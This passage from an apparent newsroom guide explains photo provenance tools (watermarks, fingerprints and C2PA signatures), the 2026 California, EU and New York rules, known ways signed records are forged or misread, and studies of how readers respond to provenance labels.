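If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a watermark that shifts each one by 0.016 changes it by about two of a JPEG's 256 levels. An editor that mixes picture and noise in equal parts multiplies both by the square root of one half, 0.71. This reduces the watermark to 0.011 per pixel, while the noise is 0.71, about 60 times as strong. Software can still average over many pixels to find the pattern, but it has to search the rebuilt picture. The paper's argument is theoretical and its tables of results are hypothetical, so it gives no failure rate for any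 particular watermark.

A determined person can also move a watermark from one picture to another, though Young and colleagues call this difficult. A recovered manifest therefore only points to a possible original, which somebody still has to look at.

#### Fingerprints

A visual fingerprint can be computed without changing the picture. One simple method shrinks a photograph to a grid of 9 × 8 grey points and records whether each point is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. A recompressed copy of the photograph will differ in a few of these answers, while an unrelated picture will differ in about 32.

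Suppose a database reports a match when at most 10 answers differ. If the answers for unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, the chance of a false match between any two would be about 1 in 100 million, so a search through 100 million stored pictures would turn up one wrong picture on average. An outlet that published 200 pictures a day for ten years would have 730,000 pictures, and if it searched only that archive, about one search in 140 would produce a false match. Real pictures resemble one another more than coin tosses do, partly because many show similar scenes, such as a politician at a lectern. The true rates would therefore be higher, and a practical system would use longer fingerprints.

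Fingerprints also miss real matches. Cropping a tenth off one side of a photograph shifts the grid used to compute the fingerprint and changes many of its values. For the same reason, a screenshot has to be trimmed to the edges of the photograph before the search.

A careful edit changes very little of a photograph, so the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, edited to add tears, would almost certainly match the unaltered original. That match would be useful if the site displayed the original next to the edited picture, and harmful if it displayed only a green tick. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* mentions that attackers can exploit such matches to give a forged picture a genuine one's record.

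#### A permanent address

The cheapest remedy is the permanent address that Wells proposed for original files. The outlet puts the caption, the uncropped copy, the hash and the signed file on one page, at an address that never changes. It prints a short form of that address in the credit line and, for pictures that people are likely to dispute, in small type inside the frame.

A web address printed inside the frame survives screenshots and recompression. People can crop it off, and forgers can copy it onto a fake, but a reader who follows a copied address will find a different picture. In 2013, Riecks similarly advised linking to a copy on a site that keeps the metadata instead of uploading a new one.

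A search box on the outlet's site would help readers who have only a cropped copy. They could upload a screenshot, and the site would compare its fingerprint with those in the archive.

When published files and provenance records fail as evidence, the cause is usually neglect. Outlets redesign their websites, close sections and go bankrupt, and five years later a dead link will look as though the outlet withdrew the photograph. An independent archive can guard against this by keeping a second copy. Most readers won't look at the record, but in a dispute only one person needs to find the page and post the link.

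### What the law requires

#### California

California has gone furthest. The committee analysis describes a three-step plan to mark AI-generated content, mark a good share of real content, and make platforms show the marks.

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers of AI generators | Hide a machine-readable mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
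| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly delete it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden record of the device and the time, switched on by default |

The platform rules come from a 2025 law, AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom amended by signing AB 2713 on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must tell users whether a picture has provenance data or a digital signature, and must name the AI system or capture device if the data include it. As far as technically feasible, it also may not knowingly strip "system provenance data" or a signature from anything people upload to, share on or download from it. System provenance data means information about the device or the content's authenticity that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user.

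For news photographs this could be the biggest change in years, because it covers real pictures as well as AI-generated ones. It also has gaps:

- **News sites.** The definition of a platform in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. A newspaper's website doesn't seem to fit, so publishers can go on deleting their own metadata.
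- **Private messages.** A messaging service counts only if its users can send something to more than 100 people at once.
- **Broken records.** Nothing in the amended section requires a manifest to remain valid after the platform shrinks the picture. A platform could keep the manifest, skip the signing, and leave a genuine photograph looking altered.
- **Personal details.** Platforms need not keep or display personal information. That protects people, but it probably lets a platform drop a photographer's name.
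- **Exif and IPTC fields.** The rules apply to data that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Both formats might qualify, but the law names neither.

AB 2713 also removed a useful option from the 2025 law, which had let a platform meet its duty by allowing users to download the content with its data attached. Copyright owners privately complained that this would encourage piracy, so platforms may now offer the data alone, in a format that users can't easily attach to another file. A reader who gets only the data can't compute the picture's hash and has to trust that the platform matched the data to the right picture.

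AB 853 sets the penalty at $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A platform that broke one rule all year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a court might count violations differently.

The camera rule applies only to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, and only where compliance is technically feasible. Photographers keep cameras for many years, so most pictures will have no provenance record until long after 2028.

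Another law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it extends the marking duty to AI generators of any size that are publicly accessible in California, where previously the duty covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The law also exempts "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing or colour changes, so a real photograph that an editor only crops with an AI tool should not need an AI mark.

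#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A Code of Practice published in June recommends several layers of marking, so that one can survive if another is lost. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that the Code is voluntary.

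Article 50 places duties on companies that provide AI systems and on those that use them to publish deepfakes or certain texts. It does not require platforms that host other people's pictures to keep the mark, or camera makers to add one. A picture generated by a company that complies will therefore start with a mark but may lose it at the first upload. The rules help a photographer with a real picture only by making it slightly more likely that a fake has a mark.

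#### New York

New York's recent legislation on visible labels does not help a photographer if a platform deletes the signature that a camera attached to a genuine picture. Since 9 June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose AI-generated people who appear in place of actors, according to the Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’* (2026). The same month, the legislature passed the NY FAIR News Act, which is about disclosing AI in news content, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Manfredi's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). Both measures concern what publishers and advertisers tell people about their use of AI.

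## How a signed record can be forged or misread

From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to show users the provenance data attached to a picture. That data will appear to most people as a short label, so forgers will gain more from a false label than they do today. Some ways to mislead people with a signed record cost no money, while others require control of a phone's software or a stolen key.

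### A genuine record under a false caption

The easiest way to mislead people with a signed photograph is to leave the file and its record unchanged and describe the picture falsely. For example, someone can post a signed photograph of last year's flood with the words "this morning". The photograph still passes every check, because the signature covers the file but not the words of the post. A newspaper's identity signature can cover its own caption, but that doesn't stop a stranger from posting the photograph with a different one.

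Anyone who opens the record will see a signed capture date that contradicts the post. A platform could save readers this step by showing the date beside the picture, as long as it uses a signed date. Young and colleagues, in their assessment for Microsoft, describe an attack in which someone changes the Exif date of a real photograph to make a current event look old or an old disaster look new. A checker that displays unsigned data then shows the false date. They warn that laws like California's could encourage this, because the data platforms must show may include Exif and IPTC fields.

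### An AI picture whose record omits the AI

The C2PA standard doesn't require a signer to declare that a picture came from a generator. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tests the consequences on 500 generated pictures, each with a hidden 256-bit watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Copies were then signed with two different manifests. One declared the generator, and the other recorded only that somebody had edited the picture in a photo program.

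Both manifests were valid. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify page showed the accurately labelled copy as AI-generated and the other as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate, which a commercial certificate would have avoided. The second copy had a validly signed manifest implying human work and a readable watermark identifying it as AI-generated. The researchers call this an "Integrity Clash".

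One proposed remedy is to check both the signed record and the watermark and compare the results. The watermark detector counts how many of the 256 hidden bits match the expected ones, and reports a watermark if at least 75% do. On average, unmarked pictures matched 50.2% of the bits and watermarked ones 99.9%. If the bits in unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, fewer than one such picture in a trillion would reach 75%. The watermark also survived JPEG compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot, with every picture still matching at least 90% of the bits. The joint check sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals.

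That perfect score was achieved under favorable conditions, since the researchers chose the watermark, embedded it and ran the detector. A forger can use a generator that adds no watermark, so there is no watermark to contradict the false manifest. The researchers concede that this is arguably the more dangerous case.

The joint check could also wrongly flag real photographs. If an editor blurs a number plate with an AI tool and the program doesn't record the edit, the watermark and the manifest will conflict even though the picture is genuine. An OpenAI watermark similarly turned up in Ro Khanna's genuine picture. A picture desk should treat a conflict as a reason to ask for the camera's file. It should also ask for that file, even without a conflict, when a chain of manifests begins with an edit and contains no capture.

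### Real pictures made to look fake

An attacker can use accurate labels to discredit a real photograph. In another attack that Young and colleagues describe, the attacker opens the photograph in an AI editor, makes a trivial change and saves it. The editor accurately records that AI modified the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports that the image is AI-generated or AI-modified, and the attacker posts the report as proof that the event never happened. In a variation, the attacker generates a lookalike with AI, gets a detector to correctly identify it as synthetic, and uses that verdict against the original.

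Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show a thumbnail of the earlier version and mark the region that changed. A reader could then see, for example, that AI had altered a patch of sky. Publishing the original and its hash lets readers make much the same comparison without a signed record.

Public checking tools are still bad at telling edited photographs from AI-generated ones. In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check a picture for its SynthID watermark. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the site recognises only pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak also showed Google's chatbot Gemini a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini replied that somebody had added Grimace to a real photograph.

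Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported probable errors in the opposite direction. Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even a correct "made or edited" result is of little use in a dispute, because it can mean either that the whole image was generated or that a real photograph had a minor edit.

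### Photographing a screen

In a method called recapture, a forger displays an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photographs it with a signing camera. The signature will be valid because the camera did record that light at that time. The blogger Goedecke suspects that the forger would have to be careful to make the result look real. No software update can rule out recapture, but a screen is flat, fairly dim and limited in detail, and a full-size original may reveal all of this.

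The exposure settings are the easiest to check. The average brightness a camera measures, in candelas per square metre, is roughly 0.125 × 2^EV, where EV is the exposure value described earlier.

- A scene in full sun has an exposure value of about 15, so its brightness is 0.125 × 32,768 ≈ 4,100.
- An ordinary monitor shows white at about 300, and a typical picture on it might average a fifth of that, or 60. This gives an exposure value of about 9.

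A signed file that shows a bright midday sky but records an exposure value of 9 needs explaining, because the light was about 60 times too weak for that scene. The camera may have photographed a display. The test is useless for scenes at night or indoors, and a brighter display makes the mismatch smaller.

Detail can also reveal that a camera photographed a monitor. A 4K monitor has about 8.3 million pixels, so a 45-megapixel camera records each one with five or six sensor cells. The original file will look unusually soft or show the monitor's grid, but the 1,200 × 800 web copy will hide both. A photograph of a large, fine print will not show such a grid.

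Some cameras record the distance at which they focused, which can help reveal that a picture was taken of a screen. A distance of 60 centimetres, for example, is implausible for a crowd across a square. Sony's depth data serve the same purpose. Neighbouring frames also help if the photographer moved between them, because a nearby lamp post in a real street shifts against the buildings behind it, while everything in an image on a screen shifts together.

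A forger can anticipate each of these checks, though passing all of them at once takes considerable skill. The bigger problem is that most readers will see a valid signature from a real camera and won't do any of the checks.

### Changing what the signature doesn't cover

C2PA lets a signing program leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS position from the hash. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 study led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), researchers replaced the position in a signed Pixel photograph with a false one. ProofMode's validator, an approved product, displayed the false position and didn't detect the change.

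They suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures instead. Until someone builds that, a checker should treat a location shown beside a valid signature like any other Exif field and compare it with the landmarks and shadows in the photograph.

A related weakness is that someone can remove a photograph's timestamp and attach another. The camera's signature protects the picture, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original one.

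Replacing a signature's timestamp with a new one from an honest timestamp authority by itself makes the signature look newer than it is, because the authority confirms only the current time. This could help someone pass off a photograph of last year's riot as this week's, or claim that an agency signed a picture only after people had questioned it. A capture time inside the signed claim doesn't change, so a checker should compare it with the timestamp.

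The security researcher David Buchanan has shown how to make a signed picture look older than it is. In August 2026 he photographed a lottery ticket, had the picture signed and timestamped before the draw, and altered it afterwards to show the winning numbers. The timestamp authority had worked properly, and the signature and timestamp still passed. Buchanan reports in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) that no checking tool he could find flagged anything unusual, although the alteration was deliberately crude.

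This trick needs a dishonest signer who prepares the file in advance, so a stranger can't use it on a picture that an agency has already signed. But a hoaxer could use it to make a photograph of an explosion appear to predate the explosion. Banning unprotected regions wouldn't work, because some file formats need them. Buchanan proposes that the standard list which parts of each format a signer may leave unprotected, and that validators enforce the list. An ordinary hash of the whole file, published or deposited with an archive before the draw, would have exposed the change.

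### Cameras that sign the wrong picture

In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could, in at least one situation, sign a photo it shouldn't have. A photographer known as Horshack had found the flaw, and later made a Z6 III sign an AI-generated image.

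Nikon paused the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate issued to date, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. That was the right decision, but it also meant that photographers who had signed genuine news pictures with the new firmware now had files with revoked certificates.

Google's Pixel Camera app was also vulnerable, even though it had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating in C2PA's conformance programme (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). In August 2026, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture with a C2PA record that presented it as an unedited photograph from that app. He also posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera". Google removed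 the label, apparently by hand.

Buchanan didn't need to steal the secret key. Young and colleagues had described the general problem in January. Hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but little can stop a program the attacker controls from using it. They thought the problem was fairly manageable on phones, which now looks optimistic.

Buchanan reported that the necessary software flaws were public at the time, even for fully updated Pixels. Google can fix those flaws, but he argues that some of the other weaknesses are in the hardware and that updates can't realistically fix them. He also notes that governments and phone forensics companies stockpile unpublished flaws, so the people an investigative reporter has most reason to fear could forge capture records.

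A validator can't detect this kind of forgery, because the certificate and the signature are both genuine. Examining the published original may still expose it. An AI-generated picture shouldn't contain the fixed pattern that a particular phone's sensor leaves in its other photographs, though phones process their pictures so heavily that the pattern may be hard to find. Neighbouring frames and other witnesses also help. Apple is trying to automate part of this examination by scoring raw sensor data. Before Apple released its system, Buchanan expected Apple's control of the whole device to push forgers towards photographing screens.

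### Revoked and expired certificates

When a key leaks or a camera malfunctions, the issuer revokes the certificate. Revocation has no effect if validators don't check for it, and C2PA makes that check optional. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that months after Nikon revoked the certificate for Horshack's AI-generated image, Adobe's Inspect page still showed the signature as valid. Another approved validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

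C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy. It permits the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator asks a server about a certificate when somebody checks a picture, so the server's operator can learn what people are looking at. It forbids the use of lists of all revoked certificates, which issuers can publish and each validator can download and consult privately. The UMBC researchers argue that this is backwards, since lists protect privacy better, and they seem right. A list of a million revoked certificates with 20-byte serial numbers would take up only 20 megabytes, and Apple's devices already check reference images against a stored list.

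Checking a picture can expose private information even without OCSP. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports that validators that work by upload receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time. A checker that ran on the user's device still contacted a server every minute during a session. A reporter with an unpublished photograph should therefore use a program that works offline. Such a program can't check a server for recent revocations, but a downloaded list would also solve that problem.

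C2PA intends a manifest to remain valid indefinitely, even if the issuer later revokes the certificate or it expires, which is sensible for honest pictures. Suppose a thief copies a camera's key on 1 March and the maker revokes the certificate on 1 June. A validator should still accept a picture timestamped in February but reject one from April, even if it is genuine. To do this, it needs information about the theft and a timestamp it can trust. Young and colleagues similarly point out that even a good validator will accept AI-generated pictures signed with a stolen certificate until somebody reports the theft and updates the list of trusted signers.

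Certificates that forgers make themselves are a smaller problem, because validators should show a warning when the issuer isn't on the official trust list. That list contained 26 certificates when Goedecke looked. In the watermark experiment, one validator did show a warning.

Genuine pictures can also fail validation. Arizona's Secretary of State signed a picture in a pilot project, and it passed validation in January 2025. A year later two validators rejected it, though nobody had changed the file. Readers could easily mistake such a rejection for a sign of tampering. The UMBC researchers note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and a newspaper's archive has to last for decades.

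A trusted timestamp is the remedy for expiring certificates, but the camera normally has to be online to get one. Google (2025) designed the Pixel 10 to produce trusted timestamps on the phone itself, so that a photograph of a remote waterfall, for example, can still have one. Buchanan hasn't tested that feature but is highly sceptical of it. C2PA also provides for manifests that add a timestamp. A newsroom should check its signed archive at least once a year and add timestamps before the certificates expire.

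### Five security goals, and C2PA's response

The UMBC study was the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Its team included a researcher from the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, a prominent critic of the standard. They examined version 2.2 of the specifications, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme.

The researchers also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers describe mathematically the messages each party sends and receives, and assume an attacker who can intercept, delete and replace them but can't break the cryptography. Software then searches for every sequence of events that would look normal to an honest party. The protocol has a flaw if any of those sequences leaves the signing tool and the validator with conflicting information. The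 analysis showed that the two can end up with different timestamps.

They judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims only the first two, and the researchers consider the other three essential for any such system.

| Goal | What a validator should do | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect changes to the record | It can accept a record signed with a compromised key |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | It can accept a file signed with a compromised key |
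| Timestamp agreement | Agree with the signing tool about the time | Someone can replace the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | Give the same result as other approved validators | Adobe's page and Verifieddit disagreed about the Nikon image |
| Strong file integrity | Detect any change anywhere in the file | Someone can change the Pixel's location |

The researchers conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 meet none of the five goals. They miss the first two because validators accept compromised keys. The researchers call the cryptography itself battle-tested, and someone who changes the protected pixels of a properly signed picture without a usable key will still break the signature. The result therefore does not mean that anybody could alter a signed news photograph unnoticed.

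According to the study, the conformance programme approves products largely on the companies' own statements, without examining how the products work or reading their source code, and it sets no security requirements for validators. This explains how two approved validators could contradict each other. Young and colleagues are more positive, saying that the programme now enforces security levels for signing certificates and that a public register lists the approved products. Those are improvements, but Buchanan forged a record from a product at the highest level. A newsroom should treat the level as a description of the product's design, and ask the vendor whether outsiders have attacked it.

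The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, because they fear that people will trust false pictures and dismiss genuine ones. Their advice is sound for an editor who would publish a stranger's photograph because it passed validation. It is a weaker objection to an outlet signing its own pictures, since the outlet knows who took them and can produce the originals.

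C2PA doesn't seem to have published a separate reply to the study. Its own claims have always been modest in one respect: the C2PA security documents promise detection of tampering and no protection against somebody removing the record completely. Some of the researchers' suggestions went into version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, and into the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their concerns. They still want C2PA to do the following:

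- require validators to check for revoked certificates
- tie timestamps securely to the picture
- protect the whole file
- make validators agree with one another
- have independent auditors examine approved products

Buchanan's lottery ticket, four months after version 2.4, depended on two of these gaps.

### Combining the manifest, watermark and fingerprint

Young and colleagues examined whether combining several methods could give a more reliable answer than using one. They considered files that a company generates and signs on its own servers, each with a manifest, an invisible watermark and a visual fingerprint linked by a database. Checking the manifest can give three results, and checking the watermark or the fingerprint can give five each. Of the 75 combinations (3 × 5 × 5), they count 60 as possible after errors and attacks.

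Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence that the file and its record are unchanged since signing. All 20 fall into one of two situations:

- The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and the hash matches.
- The manifest is gone, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

A fingerprint shows only that two pictures are similar, so it never produces high confidence. Young and colleagues see it as a tool for investigators who can compare the pictures themselves.

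Both situations require an exact match between hashes. A screenshot or resized copy can't provide one, even if its watermark survives, so the copies people usually argue about will never qualify. Young and colleagues recommend that public checkers consider showing only high-confidence results. This would prevent many of the misunderstandings described above, but readers would get no answer about most of the news photographs they see on social media. For those, a checker could show the recovered original beside the copy, without a verdict, and let readers compare the two.

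A high-confidence result is also less reliable for a photograph than for an AI-generated image. Microsoft can confirm that a record is accurate if its own servers made and signed the picture, but a camera's record is only as reliable as the camera. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and that cameras need secure hardware. They still expect governments and organised criminals to be able to defeat all three methods.

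### What each failure defeats

Each failure still has a check that can expose it or clear a genuine picture, though some checks need an experienced analyst and a full-size file.

| Failure | Evidence it defeats | Check that still works |
|---|---|---|
| False caption on a genuine picture | None is false, so the original and both signatures pass | Signed capture date, landmarks, weather |
| Record that omits the use of AI | Exif; the publisher's signature, if the desk believed the picture | Watermark and manifest read together; a request for the camera's file |
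| Trivial AI edit that makes a real picture look fake | None, if the outlet has published the original | Comparison with the original and its earlier hash |
| Photograph of a screen | Exif, the camera's signature, the publisher's signature; the original, unless somebody examines it closely | Exposure and focus settings, neighbouring frames, other people's pictures |
| Changed location in an unprotected part of the file | Exif, even in a signed file | Landmarks and shadows; hash of the whole file |
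| Replaced timestamp | The signing date of the camera's or publisher's signature | Signed capture time; a hash published on a known date |
| Picture altered by its own signer | The camera's signature and its timestamp | Hash of the whole file, recorded by somebody else at the time |
| Camera or phone made to sign a fake | Exif, the camera's signature, the publisher's signature; the original, unless somebody examines it closely | Sensor pattern, neighbouring frames, other witnesses |
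| Stolen key | Whichever signature the key makes | Up-to-date revocation check; the outlet's own website and archive |
| Expired certificate on a genuine picture | The camera's or publisher's signature | Trusted timestamp; published original and its hash |

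## Showing readers the record and answering a claim of fakery

Checks can expose a forged picture or confirm a real one only if somebody looks at the evidence, and most readers will spend a few seconds on it at best. A newsroom therefore needs a short account of each picture that readers won't misread, and a fuller file ready in case someone calls the picture fake.

### Early experiments, 2021 to 2023

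In 2021 Sherman and colleagues compared ways of telling viewers where a video came from. They concluded that a notice should be short, specific about the source and the edits, and placed where it doesn't interrupt the viewer. They measured only whether people understood the notices, not whether the notices changed anyone's beliefs.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK an imitation Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with an icon on each item that opened a C2PA-style history. When the history showed that someone had combined pictures to deceive, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

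Honest items fared worse. About half of the participants saw a feed in which some of the records were faulty. "Incomplete" meant that somebody had edited the file in a program that doesn't write C2PA records, and "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record. The average changes for items whose claims were true were:

| Record shown | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
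|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed where every record was normal | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Normal, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The first row is too close to zero to count as an effect, while the last is more than a quarter of the scale. Participants seem to have mistaken a fault in the record for a fault in the picture. One liked that the icon changed colour because it pointed to a possible problem "with the image". In a real newsroom, the most likely cause of an invalid record is a server shrinking the file.

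Each mixed feed had only two posts with incomplete records and two with invalid ones, and the participants had just seen an introduction to the icons, so I wouldn't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere. The direction of the results is more believable, because three of the five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC, which both promote provenance records and had no reason to exaggerate the damage.

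The researchers also tried three icon designs and four names, from "Content Credentials" to "Content Provenance", and detected no difference between them. In written comments, some people said they wouldn't have noticed the icon without the introduction. One wondered whether "Getty Images" in the history meant a stock photo, and another took "Adobe" to mean that someone had manipulated the picture. This is a problem for C2PA because the main signature on a manifest now comes from the tool, so a label that names only the signer will often show "Adobe" beside an honestly cropped photo.

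### Labels on news photographs

The largest experiment on news pictures is by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In late 2024 they recruited 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw previews of six articles, three from an outlet that their country's public trusts and three from one it trusts less (BBC News and The Sun in the UK, for example). Under the pictures was no label, a logo, a label with the source, date and place and a note on edits, or a full panel that also described the checks and gave more detail on the edits. The figures are points on seven-point scales, compared with no label:

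| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its pictures | How clear the picture's origin seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date, place and edit note | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

More detail produced more trust at every step, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on age, gender or politics. Half a point is a fair amount, since the trusted and less trusted outlets started only about one point apart. The logo alone had no measurable effect on trust in American outlets.

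The effect would probably be smaller on a live site. The panel was already open under the picture, and Trattner and colleagues concede that this prominence probably inflated the effect. Most of the articles were about business and finance, where few people are suspicious of pictures. The researchers also wrote some of the missing details themselves and used the same placeholder text for edits. Participants had no way to check what the panel said, so a false panel of the same length would probably have worked just as well. I think this is the strongest reason for tying the visible text to something an outsider can test, such as the original file.

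The BBC's own research was less encouraging. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) describes the effect on trust as mainly neutral, with some signs of an increase, including among people who don't use the BBC. People citing this work usually repeat that 83% trusted the media more after seeing the labels. That figure comes from a limited trial of 1,200 people who chose to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about readers in general.

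Few readers open a label to learn more. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues showed 202 people news articles with no label, a simplified C2PA label, or an "Image Trust Score" graded like a food label, in colour or in black and white. Between 2% and 6% of participants in the labelled groups clicked for an explanation, perhaps one to three people in each group. All three labels raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture, even though the labels described only the picture. When asked what the label meant, 44% wrongly chose "How trustworthy the article is". The share who misunderstood it is probably higher, because the researchers also accepted "How much of the picture is real/fake" as correct, and a provenance record doesn't measure that.

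A small study of war images had a similar result. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) presents a feed in which people who post AI-made or AI-edited pictures explain what they did and why. The 15 viewers who tried it on posts about the conflict between the US and Iran used the explanations, but approving of an explanation didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That seems healthy, though it suggests that a label may not settle an argument.

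A plain credit line does even less. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, with either the real agency photograph or a closely matched AI-generated one. Of those shown the real photograph, 47.2% said it was AI-generated when it had no credit and 42.9% when it carried the agency's credit, compared with 45.8% for the unlabelled AI picture. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, but that would still mean they couldn't tell that a genuine agency photograph was real.

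People who thought the picture was AI-generated were also about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues treat this as a penalty that readers impose on the outlet. But they randomised the picture, not the belief, so part of the gap could arise because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its photographs.

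### What labels do to the pictures without them

Labelling some pictures may make readers distrust the rest, though the nearest evidence, from labels on AI-generated pictures, mostly suggests that readers trust unlabelled pictures more.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated pictures. Participants who saw AI labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures than those who didn't, but they also rejected more true claims with AI pictures. They believed more false claims with real, unlabelled photographs. The labels did not change how often people believed true claims with real photographs.

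News editors should worry most about false claims that use real photographs. These are the most common kind of misleading picture post on X, and AI labels seem to make them slightly more convincing. Participants also did not trust the labels much. In the group where every label was correct, 48.9% thought the researchers had wrongly labelled some human-made pictures as AI.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. They labelled three of the six AI pictures among twelve posts, and the labels cut belief that the events in those pictures had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Belief in unlabelled pictures, both real and AI-generated, rose by about a fifth as much.

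None of these experiments directly tested the case that matters for provenance, in which some real photographs have a record and others next to them have none. Forstner and colleagues came closest. Their participants chose their next article from four, two of them labelled, and the labels made no significant difference to the choice. This is weak evidence, though, because readers who have never relied on such labels have no reason to notice when one is missing.

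### A label for a news page

The visible line under the picture has to do nearly all the work, because so few people will open anything. For the invented Athens march used earlier, it might read:

*Taken in Athens on 10 October 2026 by [name] for the Daily Courier. Cropped and lightened. No generative AI. See the whole frame.*

This label is similar to the one Trattner and colleagues tested, which gave the source, date, place and edits, but it adds a statement about AI and a link. It names the outlet and leaves out the editing program. It also avoids the word "verified", which could lead readers to think the article has been verified too. The desk should drop the name or the city when either would put someone at risk, and should mention AI only if it knows whether AI was used.

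Describing a photograph's record in text is safer than using a symbol. Feng and colleagues cite research on encrypted messaging in which icons lowered trust and written notices raised it. Many participants in their own study wanted colours, such as "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure", but the researchers advise against this, at least until people can tell a faulty record from a false picture. The BBC reached the same view about traffic-light labels.

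The BBC has also asked people about layout, in a survey of 200 and interviews with 15. According to a joint paper by the BBC and Media Cluster Norway, 76% preferred a medium amount of information. People wanted to stay on the same page and see the picture unobstructed, and testing led the designers to a drop-down list. That list is a good place for the uncropped frame, the hash and the link to the original. None of these studies measured how the uncropped frame affects trust, so the reason to show it is what readers can do with it. Some of Feng and colleagues' participants asked to enlarge pictures and compare versions, which is encouraging.

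Faulty records need their own wording:

| What the software finds | What it often says | What a reader could understand |
|---|---|---|
| Camera record and outlet's signature both pass | "Verified" | "A camera recorded this on 10 October 2026. The Daily Courier wrote the caption." |
| No camera record, outlet's signature passes | "Incomplete" | "Published by the Daily Courier. The camera doesn't make signed records." |
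| The file no longer matches its record | "Invalid" | "This copy has changed since the Daily Courier signed it, perhaps only in size. Compare it with our copy." |

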